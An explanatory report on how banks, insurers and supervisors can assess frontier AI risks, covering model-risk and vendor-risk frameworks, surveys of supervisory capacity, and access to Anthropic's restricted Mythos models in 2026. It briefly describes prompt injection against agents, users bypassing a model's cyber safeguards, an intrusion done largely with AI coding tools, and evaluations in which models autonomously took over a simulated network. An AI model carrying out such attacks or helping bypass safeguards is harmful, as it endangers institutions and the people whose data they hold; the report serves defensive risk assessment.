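# How well banks, insurers and financial supervisors can assess frontier AI risks

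## What has to be assessed, and by whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a customer's letter, so its developer, the company that trained it, cannot know what each buyer will use it for. Two of the best-known developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. The set of frontier models changes fast. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber and, 50 days later, GPT-5.6, according to *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026).

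### Three routes of risk

A financial firm takes on risk when it uses such a model in its own work. A bank's customer chatbot may quote the wrong interest rate, and the bank is responsible for the error. An insurer's model that summarises medical reports for claims handlers may leave out the sentence that decides a claim. The risk is greater when the model runs as an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with software tools and little human direction, because a mistake can then trigger a payment. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which text hidden in material the model reads, such as an invoice, makes it follow an outsider's instructions.

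Dependence on a vendor is a separate risk, because a vendor can withdraw or alter a model that works well. A vendor is any outside company that supplies the firm with a model or a product built on one. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign users. Access returned on 1 July, according to Crisanto and colleagues. A European bank that had just moved its code scanning to Fable 5 would have gone nearly three weeks without it. An insurer whose claims software runs on one developer's model would face a growing backlog of claims if it lost access in the same way.

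Firms that depend on the same few vendors can fail together, a danger supervisors call concentration risk. If ten insurers use ten unrelated models, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing in a given month, the models will almost never all fail at once. If all ten insurers use a single model with the same chance of failing, it will fail for all of them about once every eight years. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes this point mathematically and concludes that adding more firms does not dilute the shared exposure. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but the argument does not depend on them.

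Attackers use frontier models too, so a firm is exposed even if it buys no AI. A criminal might use a model to find a flaw in a bank's payment software before the bank fixes it, or to break into the server where an insurer keeps policyholders' health records. Crisanto and colleagues describe a case from outside finance. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data, using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Standard measures such as patching software promptly could have dealt with many of the weaknesses the intruder exploited.

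### Who does the assessing

Banks and insurers divide the work among three lines of defence. The business unit that uses a model, such as the claims department for a claims model, owns the risk. A separate risk function checks the business unit, and internal audit checks whether the first two are doing their jobs. In its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the main US bank supervisors, says that business units should give the people who check a model all the information they need, that risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict the model's use, and that an auditor who has helped with the checking should not audit the whole arrangement. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors likewise wants insurers to build operational resilience into the three lines.

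The board of directors sits above them. It decides how much risk the firm will accept and usually leaves the execution to senior management, but it remains responsible for the result. According to Crisanto and colleagues, supervisors have started to stress that board members need some knowledge of AI themselves, because supervisors want boards to treat AI-driven cyber risk as a strategic matter and not simply hand it to the security team.

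A supervisor is a public authority that oversees banks or insurers, and an examiner is a member of its staff who inspects them. In the United States, the FDIC shares the supervision of banks with the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the individual states. An examiner judges how the firm manages a risk, so the main evidence is the firm's own list of models, validation reports and audit findings. If the firm has missed something about a model, the examiner is likely to miss it too, unless the supervisor has its own means of finding out. OCC examiners have had a framework for reviewing AI since November 2026. The agency announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a title that reflects the US government's new term for AI.

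### Model risk and third-party risk

Firms could build on model risk management, the discipline by which a firm lists, independently validates and monitors the models it relies on. Its modern American form dates from the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the OCC. The two agencies defined model risk as the "potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs". A model can contain errors, or people can apply a sound model to something it does not suit. As a remedy, the agencies proposed "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who have the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed.

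Validation has three elements, which are easiest to follow with an ordinary model, such as one a bank has built to estimate how likely a borrower is to default within a year.

- Conceptual soundness: validators read the design documents, question the choice of variables, and check that the borrowers in the development data resemble the bank's own.
- Ongoing monitoring: once the model is in use, staff verify its inputs, compare its estimates with those of another model, and track how often loan officers override it. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision.
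- Outcomes analysis: the bank compares predictions with events. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default, and 45 defaults would send it back to its developers.

The bank reviews each model at least once a year and validates any material change.

A language model fits this scheme badly because the 2011 definition covers only methods with a quantitative output, which excludes text such as a drafted letter. In a footnote, the agencies asked for "a rigorous control process" for more qualitative tools but didn't say what it should contain. Their April 2026 revision, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative and agentic AI. The three elements are still a natural starting point for a validator examining a frontier model.

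Third-party risk management is how a firm checks a vendor before signing, during the contract and at exit. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors sets out the five stages that US agencies adopted in June 2023: planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring, and termination. In planning, the bank asks why it wants the service and whether it has the staff to oversee it. Due diligence covers the vendor's finances, security, resilience and subcontractors. The contract sets the bank's rights to information, to audit and to leave. Monitoring checks whether the vendor keeps its promises. The process is a cycle because what the bank learns can lead it to renegotiate, or to leave and plan again. Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, the bank is as responsible throughout as if it did the work itself.

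### How a frontier model strains both

When a bank buys a frontier model to summarise loan files for its credit officers, its validators have no in-house designers to consult. The FDIC tells banks to demand evidence of how the vendor developed the product, along with test results and a clear account of its limits. A company that sells credit scores can supply this because it knows what the scores are for, but the developer of a general-purpose model has probably never tested it on loan files like the bank's.

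Due diligence is harder still when a software vendor has built its product on another company's model, because the bank then has no contract with the model's developer. If a vendor will not share information, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies suggest that the bank record the gap, look for other evidence, add controls or consider a different vendor. They also suggest that banks with little bargaining power may do better by negotiating as a group. Switching vendors helps less with frontier AI, because there are few developers and another may disclose just as little.

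The bank also cannot inspect a closed model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds, because the developer keeps them private, usually along with the training data. This removes much of the evidence for conceptual soundness, since the bank cannot check whether the training data contained anything like its loan files. For vendor models with hidden code, the FDIC points banks to benchmarking and to sensitivity analysis, in which a validator changes an input slightly and observes the output. With a credit model, the validator can raise the applicant's income by 1% and see whether the score moves sensibly. A forty-page loan file allows no equivalent adjustment. The validator can reword a paragraph or reorder the documents and look for changes in the summary, which is worth doing but leaves nearly all possible inputs untested.

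The output can also differ when the same file goes in twice. There is no later event, such as a default, to compare a summary with, so a person has to grade it. If graders read 100 summaries and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. For a bank with 20,000 files a year, that would mean 600 summaries with serious errors. The contract can easily specify how quickly the service must respond, but the bank and vendor have to agree on a way of grading summaries before it can specify how good they must be.

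Finally, the vendor may release a new version of the model. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, imagine a hedge fund whose trading signal relies on a licensed model that turns news text into numbers. The vendor upgrades the model and the fund's returns shift, but no alarm goes off because no single component has broken. They argue that the 2011 approach assumes a model's outputs stay stable between reviews. This is a little unfair, because the guidance asks for continuous monitoring and for fresh validation after any material change. But a bank can only validate a change it knows about. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies recommend contract terms that require a vendor to give notice of significant changes, and their examples are mergers, subcontractors and key staff, not new model versions. The OCC has since warned its examiners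 that validating such systems at a single point in time may not be enough, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Switching vendors does not solve the problem either, since the replacement model also needs validation.

Third-party risk management and model validation do not cover an AI model used by an attacker, because the bank has no contract with the attacker and no system of its own to validate. The bank therefore depends on its cyber defences and on what others publish about the abilities of current models.

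Much of that published knowledge comes from the system card, the report in which a developer describes a new model's tests, known faults and safeguards and gives its own judgement of the risk. Many of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. One of these, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent evidence of a real software flaw and asks it to produce a working attack. Crisanto and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview completed 157 of 898 such tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 120. These figures compare the models on one skill and do not give the probability of a break-in at a particular bank. The developer also sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards, and uses test results to decide whether the model has reached them. The FDIC's existing rule for bank validators treats a model's developer as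 an important source of information, but not an objective or sufficient one.

### The four parts of capacity

To assess a model's risks, an institution needs people, access to the model, information and enough time to reach a sound judgement. The people need to be able to design tests, interpret the results and understand the business that will use the model. A bank that hires consultants needs less of this expertise itself, but the FDIC still expects someone inside the bank to be able to understand and evaluate the consultants' work.

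Access means being able to run the model. For most commercial models a subscription is enough, but Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including JPMorgan Chase. In June 2026 it extended access to about 150 more. Anyone else had to rely on what those with access chose to publish. Information means what outsiders cannot easily learn by testing the model, such as where the training data came from, past incidents and planned changes.

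Time can run out because the business wants to launch, the vendor replaces the version under review, or attackers catch up. Crisanto and colleagues note a rough estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, that leading open-source models were four to seven months behind closed ones in July 2026. A bank that learns of a dangerous new ability in a closed model has perhaps that long before attackers can get something similar without safeguards.

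A body can have one of these and lack the others. A large bank may have access to a restricted model but no staff who know how to test it, while a supervisor with good testers may not be allowed to run it. The 2011 guidance covers the competence of validators at length. It covers access in less detail, which is seldom a problem when the bank's own staff have built the model. Lack of access would have stopped a foreign bank halfway through testing Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, however good its testers were.

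## What surveys show about who can assess AI

Several organisations surveyed supervisors and financial firms about AI in late 2025 and early 2026. The surveys contain a lot about the use of AI and some evidence on the ability to assess it, but none measured the ability to assess frontier models. The results are easy to misread because these are three different abilities. An examiner uses AI when asking a chatbot to shorten a bank's annual report, and assesses AI when judging whether the bank has validated its credit model properly. To assess a frontier model, the examiner would need to test the model or judge what its developer reports about it.

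The broadest survey is *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge's business school. The Centre received answers from 628 organisations: 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 authorities such as central banks and insurance supervisors.

The Cambridge SupTech Lab trains authorities in "suptech", the technology supervisors use in their own work. It publishes the *State of SupTech Report* with the firm Digital Transformation Solutions, and 148 authorities answered the 2025 survey. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, including representatives of Digital Transformation Solutions, give the main results in an S&P Global article that paraphrases the survey questions.

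Ncontracts' *The State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026* (2026) covers how financial firms check their vendors. Ncontracts sells software for that purpose. The survey had 173 respondents, according to the company's press release (Ncontracts, 2026), and their employers included banks, credit unions and mortgage companies, according to Ncontracts' *Top Insights from the 2026 TPRM Survey* (2026). *Supervision Benchmarks 2026*, in which the trade publication Central Banking compares supervisors' practices, has the smallest of the four samples, with 35 institutions.

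| Survey | Date | Who answered | Question closest to capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025 to January 2026 | 130 authorities (also 352 firms and 146 vendors) | What constrains the authority in monitoring AI in finance | 54% chose insufficient AI technical expertise |
| State of SupTech 2025, in Fernández and colleagues | Published December 2025 | 148 authorities | Capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models | 54% called it insufficient |
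| Ncontracts | November 2025 to January 2026 | 173 professionals at financial firms | Confidence that the firm's vendor programme can "effectively identify and manage" AI risks | 4% very confident, none extremely confident |
| Central Banking | 2026 | 35 supervisory institutions | Areas in which the institution uses AI | 74% named at least one |

### Three quarters or 2%

Central Banking finds that about three quarters of supervisors use AI. Fernández and colleagues find that 2% make widespread use of generative AI, which produces text or code. Both figures can be right because the questions were different.

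For *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*, Central Banking asked institutions where they applied AI tools. Of the 35 that replied, 25.7% chose "NA – no AI use at present". The rest count as users, including any authority where only a few people use a chatbot to shorten documents. Summarising and preparing documents are the most common uses, while 45.7% of the institutions use AI to analyse data.

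The SupTech survey grouped authorities by their progress with generative AI. For 36%, it did not yet apply to their work, and 30% were exploring it. Another 16% had pilots and 16% had limited deployment. Only 2%, or about three authorities, described sustained deployment with continuous improvement. Fernández and colleagues write at one point that only 2% report deploying generative AI tools at all, but their own breakdown contradicts this. Including pilots and limited deployment brings the total to 34%, which is a fairer comparison with Central Banking's figure.

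That still leaves a gap of 40 percentage points. Central Banking counted every kind of AI, including older statistical methods, and its survey is more recent. Use seems to be growing fast, as the 2025 benchmark put it at 24.2%. Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* gives that year's sample as 33 institutions, so users went from eight of 33 to 26 of 35. These samples are small, and even if the 35 institutions were a random sample of supervisors, the true share of users could be anywhere from about 58% to 86%.

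In the Cambridge Centre's data, only 24% of authorities use no foundation model, the Centre's term for a large general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude, so about three quarters use at least one. Yet 81% of the same authorities have not gone beyond piloting AI in their own work. Both figures can be true because an authority's staff can use ChatGPT every day even if its inspections use no AI system.

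### What supervisors say they cannot do

Survey answers about assessing other organisations' AI are much less positive. In the SupTech survey, 54% of authorities reported insufficient capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models, and 56% reported limited internal capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation. The second question is broader because it could include digital currencies or new payment systems.

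The Cambridge Centre asked authorities what constrained them in monitoring AI in finance and let them choose several answers. Across all 130 authorities, 68% chose limited internal expertise or resources, 54% chose insufficient AI technical expertise, and only 17% reported no major constraint. The 54% figure matches the SupTech result, but this is weak confirmation because many of the same authorities may have answered both surveys, which come from Cambridge teams with overlapping networks.

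Few authorities collect the information they would need for an assessment either. About 120 answered the Centre's questions on this.

- On how far firms have adopted AI, 24% collect data, 34% plan to start within two years and 43% have no plan to.
- On firms' dependence on outside AI vendors, 18% collect data and 45% have no plan to.
- On model risk, data quality and governance, 16% collect data.
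- On AI-related cyber risks and defences, 13% collect data, although 59% of authorities place cyber and operational resilience among the top risks.
- On bias and discrimination, 5% collect data.

A supervisor of 60 insurers that has never asked which models they use cannot tell whether five or 50 of them depend on the same developer. If that developer withdraws a model, the supervisor first has to contact the insurers to find out which ones use it. Firms do not seem to be the obstacle to collecting this information, since only 8% of authorities complained of reluctance or slow replies from them. But an authority that has never asked for much information would not know how firms would respond.

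Fernández and colleagues argue that slow adoption limits supervisors' ability to assess the models firms use. The Cambridge Centre goes further, saying that supervisors must adopt AI agents to keep up with the systems they oversee. Using AI can help, since a person who has seen a chatbot invent a legal reference will know to ask a bank how it catches such errors. But most supervisors use AI for summaries, which does not teach them to design a test or judge whether a bank's test sample was large enough. An authority could also assess firms' AI well without deploying any, if it hired good validators or made firms pay for independent audits. Fernández and colleagues partly accept this, writing that supervisors do not need to match firms' technology and that independent validation and auditing can cover gaps in skill. Settling the question would require comparing each authority's use of AI with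 its ability to assess firms' AI, and the published results do not allow that.

The Centre's findings on training have the same limitation, since they concern obstacles to adopting AI rather than assessing it. Lack of AI training is a problem for 48% of authorities and only 17% of firms, while similar shares (47% and 41%) have difficulty finding AI specialists. The same specialists could presumably help to examine AI, but an authority may well assign them to build its own tools.

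### Rich and poor countries

The Centre uses the World Bank's income classes to divide authorities into 51 from advanced economies (high-income countries) and 79 from emerging or developing economies (all other countries). Authorities in the poorer countries report nearly every constraint more often.

| Constraint in monitoring AI | Advanced economies | Emerging and developing economies |
|---|---|---|
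| Limited internal expertise or resources | 57% | 75% |
| Insufficient AI technical expertise | 41% | 62% |
| Insufficient tools, infrastructure or data standards | 35% | 48% |
| Insufficient funding | 20% | 38% |
| No major constraint | 20% | 15% |

These groups are so small that chance could shift the gap in technical expertise by about 17 points in either direction, so the true difference could be slight or very large. A safer conclusion is that money helps but does not solve the problem, because more than half the authorities in rich countries still lack expertise or resources.

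The gap in use is similar. A third of authorities in advanced economies have moved beyond pilots in their own use of AI, compared with a tenth elsewhere. At the launch of the Cambridge report, the World Bank's Harish Natarajan said that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to build AI into their work, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. In the report, a World Bank team writes that many of these authorities have limited capacity to monitor AI in the firms they supervise, and that African authorities find it particularly hard to attract and keep skilled staff. Tight budgets could explain both gaps, so the fact that they occur together is poor evidence that using AI makes a supervisor better at assessing it.

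Lack of skill may be a bigger problem in these countries than lack of access. Firms there are more likely than firms in rich countries to use models from Meta (24% against 15%) and from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (18% against 11%). DeepSeek's model is open-weight, meaning its weights are published and anyone with suitable computers can run it. A supervisor with skilled staff could test such a model without the developer's permission.

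### Size and confidence among firms

Ncontracts asked firms how confident they were that their vendor programme could identify and manage AI risks. None were extremely confident, 4% were very confident, 31% were moderately confident, 38% were slightly confident and 20% were not at all confident. Firms with the most developed programmes were a little more confident, but only 3% of them were very confident and 49% were moderately confident.

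In this survey, respondents at large firms were less confident than those at small firms, even though large firms can afford specialists. At firms with more than 5,000 employees, 66% of respondents were slightly confident or not confident at all, compared with 55% at firms with up to 100 employees. The few who felt very confident all worked at firms with between 101 and 1,000 employees.

However, the finding for large firms rests on only about 12 people, roughly 7% of respondents. Some 20 respondents worked at the smallest firms. The percentages correspond to about eight out of 12 and 11 out of 20. If two more people at large firms had felt confident, their group would have been more confident than the small-firm group. The survey therefore cannot establish that large firms are less confident, though it gives reason to doubt that they are much more confident. It also provides little information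 about the biggest international banks, because its top category starts at $10 billion in assets.

Ncontracts suggests that large firms either understand the risks better or have more AI among their vendors. If they do understand the risks better, their low confidence could be a sign of competence. A validator who has tried to grade a few hundred model-written summaries knows how easy it is to miss errors, while a small credit union that has never tried may feel confident. The Cambridge Centre found a similar pattern when it asked about measuring the value of AI, which 76% of large financial institutions had difficulty doing, against 55% of all firms. Large institutions may have systems that are harder to measure, or stricter standards for what counts as measurement.

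The Ncontracts survey's questions about staff and practices are more informative than its questions about confidence. At 63% of firms, one or two full-time employees run the vendor programme, and just over half of firms have at least 300 vendors. Two people working 220 days a year could give each of 300 vendors about a day and a half. Important vendors get more time than that, because business units share the work at most firms and few vendors are critical. But a day and a half is not much time to spend on a vendor whose product contains a frontier model, and the firm may not know that it does. Most firms (72%) have only partial knowledge of which vendors use AI, and a further 16% have not looked into it.

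More firms are collecting documents about AI from their vendors (51%, up from 36% in 2025) and adding terms on AI to contracts (41%, up from 35%). One firm in five still does not monitor vendors' use of AI, and 43% say their main difficulty in vendor management is getting accurate documents on time. These figures do not measure the quality of the documents, so they do not distinguish a firm that files a vendor's one-page assurance from one that obtains detailed test results and has someone who can interpret them.

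Vendors have a low opinion of their customers' skills. The Cambridge Centre asked 131 vendors about explainability tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. A bank might use one to see whether income or postcode weighed more heavily in a loan refusal. The vendors rated 11% of clients as having no expertise in these tools, 41% as having low expertise, 41% moderate and 7% high. Half of the financial firms said they used such methods. The vendors' ratings are useful because they come from outside the firms, but vendors who sell help with explainability may have an interest in rating their clients' expertise as low. Common explainability methods also estimate the influence of defined inputs, so a firm could be good at using them and still not know how to test an agent.

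The Centre also asked firms whether they checked their AI models for bias or discrimination, and 65% of 263 firms said they did not. Some of these firms may use AI only to write software, where bias is rarely an issue. But 42% of firms ranked bias among the top AI risks, which suggests that many recognise the risk but do not measure it.

Authorities, firms and vendors also disagree about who should assess AI. In the Centre's survey, 38% of authorities placed the main responsibility for harm from AI on the regulated firm. Only 18% of firms and 16% of vendors agreed, and both groups most often preferred to assign it case by case. A firm that expects to share the blame with its vendor has less reason to pay for its own testers.

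### How many firms use OpenAI

The Cambridge Centre also asked respondents which developers' foundation models they used. OpenAI's were the most widely used in every group. Among financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. The figure for OpenAI was 85% among fintechs (young, technology-based financial companies), 64% among traditional institutions and 48% among authorities. Among all 615 organisations that answered, including vendors, it was 69%.

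The Standard describes the 69% as the share that "rely on" OpenAI, which is stronger than what the Centre measured. Respondents could name several developers, so a bank with one small OpenAI pilot counts the same as a bank that runs its whole claims process on GPT. To measure concentration risk, a supervisor would need to know which services would stop if OpenAI's models became unavailable, and how quickly each firm could move them to another developer's models.

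The figure may also be too low, because a bank can depend on OpenAI through a software vendor without knowing it. Ncontracts' results suggest that many firms could not rule this out. The numbers are also dated, as the Centre expects that market shares have changed since January 2026. Still, they show that a failure at a single developer could affect most of the firms surveyed, while only 18% of authorities were collecting data on such dependence.

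### Who chose to answer

Apart from the vendors' ratings of clients, all these figures come from people describing their own institutions. Self-reports are fairly dependable for simple facts, such as whether an authority collects data on AI adoption, but much less so for capability. People who have never seen a good evaluation of a language model have no standard for judging their own team, so they may overrate it. In the Cambridge survey, 79% of authorities wanted investment in supervisory tools and skills as a priority, and officials who hope for a bigger budget may overstate the shortage.

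Participation was voluntary. The Centre found respondents through partner organisations, direct contact and LinkedIn, and it warns that institutions more engaged in AI were probably more likely to reply. This would inflate the adoption figures and perhaps make firms look more capable than they are. Of the 352 firms in the sample, 37% have fewer than 50 employees and only 19 have more than 50,000. Just two of the 130 authorities were from North America, so the results are a poor guide to supervisors in the United States.

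Ncontracts has a commercial interest in the subject, because firms that lack confidence in their vendor programmes are likely to buy its software. More than eight in ten respondents already use dedicated software to manage vendors, which suggests that many are Ncontracts customers. Firms that rely on a spreadsheet and a shared inbox are probably more common than in the survey. Supervisors' reviews of particular firms, such as Australia's review of large banks, insurers and pension funds, are a useful check on survey answers like these.

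The 54% of authorities that report insufficient capability to assess AI is best read as a minimum for frontier models. "AI" in these surveys includes fraud filters and credit-scoring models, which banks and their examiners have handled for years. An authority may examine those competently but not know how to test an agent for prompt injection. An authority that can test agents but not examine these older models seems unlikely. The remaining 46% should not be counted as capable, because only 17% of authorities in the Cambridge survey reported no major constraint.

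The Centre and Ncontracts also finished collecting answers by the end of January 2026, before Anthropic's disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview made access to a restricted model a practical concern for banks. No survey has counted how many banks, insurers or supervisors have run their own tests on such a model, or have staff who can judge its system card.

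## Who could test Claude Mythos Preview and who relied on documents

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it considered the model's abilities too dangerous to sell to everyone. The model can find flaws in software, write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and link several exploits into one attack with little human help. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model for defence, for example to search their own code for flaws.

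### Access from April to July 2026

JPMorgan Chase is the only bank that Crisanto and colleagues name among the launch partners. The others they list are technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Nvidia. More than 50 further organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. This selection suited the aim of repairing shared software, since when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every bank that installs the update gets the fix. It did little for software that a bank had written itself, such as an old payment system, because no other organisation would search that code.

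European authorities knew no more about Claude Mythos Preview than most banks did. Anthropic and OpenAI at first gave no EU organisation access to their restricted models, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, would question bankers about the model's risks, although they knew little more about it than the ECB did. Reuters reported the ECB's plan on 15 April, as cited in *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements.

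In June, Anthropic widened the programme to more than 15 countries. Crisanto and colleagues, citing a *Financial Times* report of 2 June, write that it expanded "to around 150 organisations". This could be the new total, in which case the programme grew by fewer than 100 members, or the number added, which would bring the total above 200. The new members included the New York Stock Exchange, the payment messaging network Swift, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. None of the organisations they name is an insurer or a financial supervisor, although their list is incomplete. Of the 14 new countries they name, seven are among the EU's 27 members, so a bank in Frankfurt might have had a chance to join when a bank in Lisbon or Athens did not.

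Anthropic then released two successors that share one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders through Glasswing with some of those safeguards lifted. On 12 June, the US export directive interrupted access to both. The US government was concerned that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it search for flaws.

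Accounts differ on who lost access. Crisanto and colleagues write that Anthropic disabled the models for all foreign users, while the ESRB writes that Anthropic had to suspend them for all customers to comply. The ESRB's version fits better with the US Commerce Secretary's later decision to allow 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5. They would hardly have needed permission if only foreigners had lost access. The ESRB also describes Glasswing as "effectively halted", so European members may have lost Mythos Preview too. The government lifted the restriction on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the bypass.

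| Period in 2026 | Who could run the restricted model | Who relied on published material |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to early June | JPMorgan Chase, large technology firms, more than 50 software maintainers; the UK AI Security Institute for testing | Banks and insurers outside the programme, the ECB and other EU authorities |
| Early June to 12 June | Also Swift, the New York Stock Exchange, ENISA and others in 14 more countries | Organisations in the countries left out, and most smaller firms everywhere |
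| 12 June to 1 July | After a first cut-off, 100 vetted US organisations, including banks (Mythos 5) | All foreign banks and supervisors |
| From 1 July | Organisations that Anthropic selects (Mythos 5) | Everyone else, though anyone can again use Fable 5 with its safeguards |

Exclusion from Glasswing became less serious when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability, to the public within weeks of the Mythos announcement. Defenders who proved their identity could join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme and have fewer requests refused. A mid-sized bank outside Glasswing could therefore test a comparable model from about the end of April, if it had staff who knew how.

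### What the UK evaluation offered

The UK AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview and published its results on 13 April. For supervisors without access, those results were the main check on Anthropic's claims.

The evaluation included 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, the model has to find a flaw that testers planted in a system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Aldasoro and colleagues report that Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, more than any earlier model. GPT-5.5 later passed 71.4%. If roughly a quarter of the tasks are expert-level, one task is worth about four percentage points, so the two models performed about equally well.

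The Institute also simulated an attack on a company's network, called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and includes stealing passwords from a browser and breaking into a web application. According to the ESRB, a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) in each. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, and GPT-5.5 has also done so. Both succeeded in some of their attempts. Models released at the end of 2025 had completed 34% of the steps on average.

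The results gave institutions without access independent confirmation that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack. They also showed that a model already on public sale was as capable on the same tasks. The number of tokens used made it possible to estimate costs. Aldasoro and colleagues put a full attack at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. Repeating the Institute's ten attempts with Mythos Preview would have cost a bank perhaps $50,000 to $100,000. For most banks, the lack of permission and skilled testers would have been a bigger obstacle than the price.

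The simulated network was small and had no active defenders, so the model did not have to avoid detection. In a real bank, security staff and monitoring software watch for unusual logins and can disconnect a machine within minutes. The result therefore shows that the model can complete an attack when nobody interferes, but not how it would fare against a well-defended bank. The short tasks have a similar weakness, because each one contains a flaw that somebody put there to be found.

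Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If a model succeeded in three out of ten, its true rate could be between about 7% and 65%. But the test could also understate the danger, because models completed more steps when they could use more tokens, and a well-funded attacker could spend more than the Institute did.

Other authorities left out some of this detail when they repeated the results. The ESRB writes that, with a constant budget, the latest models "are able to complete all steps" of the simulation. A reader could easily take this to mean that they do so every time, and the ESRB doesn't mention that the simulation had no defenders. However, it often writes that models are "reportedly" able to do something, and it notes that data on real use are limited. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also relied on documents. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity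 in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of Mythos largely on Anthropic's own publications, together with the Institute's confirmation.

People without access could also look at what happened to software after the announcement. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold. Across all software, newly published critical flaws rose from about ten a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. The Firefox figure supports Anthropic's claim that the model finds real flaws. The wider count is weaker evidence, as Aldasoro and colleagues point out, because it also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws.

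### The European response

The ESRB's General Board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It adopted a formal warning on 25 June, while the US directive was in force, and published it on 7 July, six days after access returned. The accompanying note still describes access as revoked, which was out of date by then. But the episode had already shown that a foreign government could cut off access to the models at short notice.

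In the *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the ESRB describes inequalities between countries, between attackers and defenders, and between well-resourced and less well-resourced financial firms. It wants the EU and its member states to have "adequate and proportionate access" to new models. It argues that giving access to only some types of institution or some countries would split the EU's single market in finance. A bank that can search its code with the best model may become safer, or at least look safer, than an equally careful competitor in a country without access.

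The ESRB also argues that defence is harder for smaller firms. Some costs, such as software licences and specialist staff, are much the same for a bank with €5 billion in assets as for one with €500 billion, so they take up a larger share of the smaller bank's budget. Small firms also have more trouble finding specialists. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes so that firms can use frontier models together.

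The ESRB is much less specific about the authorities' own abilities. It lists the "capability of authorities" among four areas where frontier models weaken resilience, and writes in its note that authorities may have to build expertise. It also calls on the EU to scale up its "capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy" (quoted in Roux, 2026, *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns*). But the warning does not specify how many testers European supervisors need, which body should employ them or who should negotiate access with the developers.

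*ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that the ECB told banks in May to fix technical weaknesses faster, when US regulators had set no formal expectations. The ECB directly supervises 110 banks, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to their chief executives. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), required each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October, with measures, resources, responsibilities and dates.

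The plans have to cover six areas:

- protecting systems that outsiders can reach, such as those connected to the internet
- finding flaws and installing patches (software updates that repair them) faster and in larger numbers
- better monitoring and detection, including defensive tools that use AI
- governance, budgets, staff training and checks on suppliers
- stronger internal barriers, so that an intruder in one system cannot easily reach others, and the replacement of outdated technology
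- response, recovery and the exchange of information with other institutions

Most of this is ordinary cybersecurity, and Buch writes that the new models bring faster and larger attacks rather than entirely new risks. A bank could write a good plan without running Mythos Preview. Buch asks boards to consider whether they have enough staff for the work, but she does not ask whether the bank can run a frontier model or employs anyone who could test one. The ECB may therefore not learn from the plans which banks can assess such a model.

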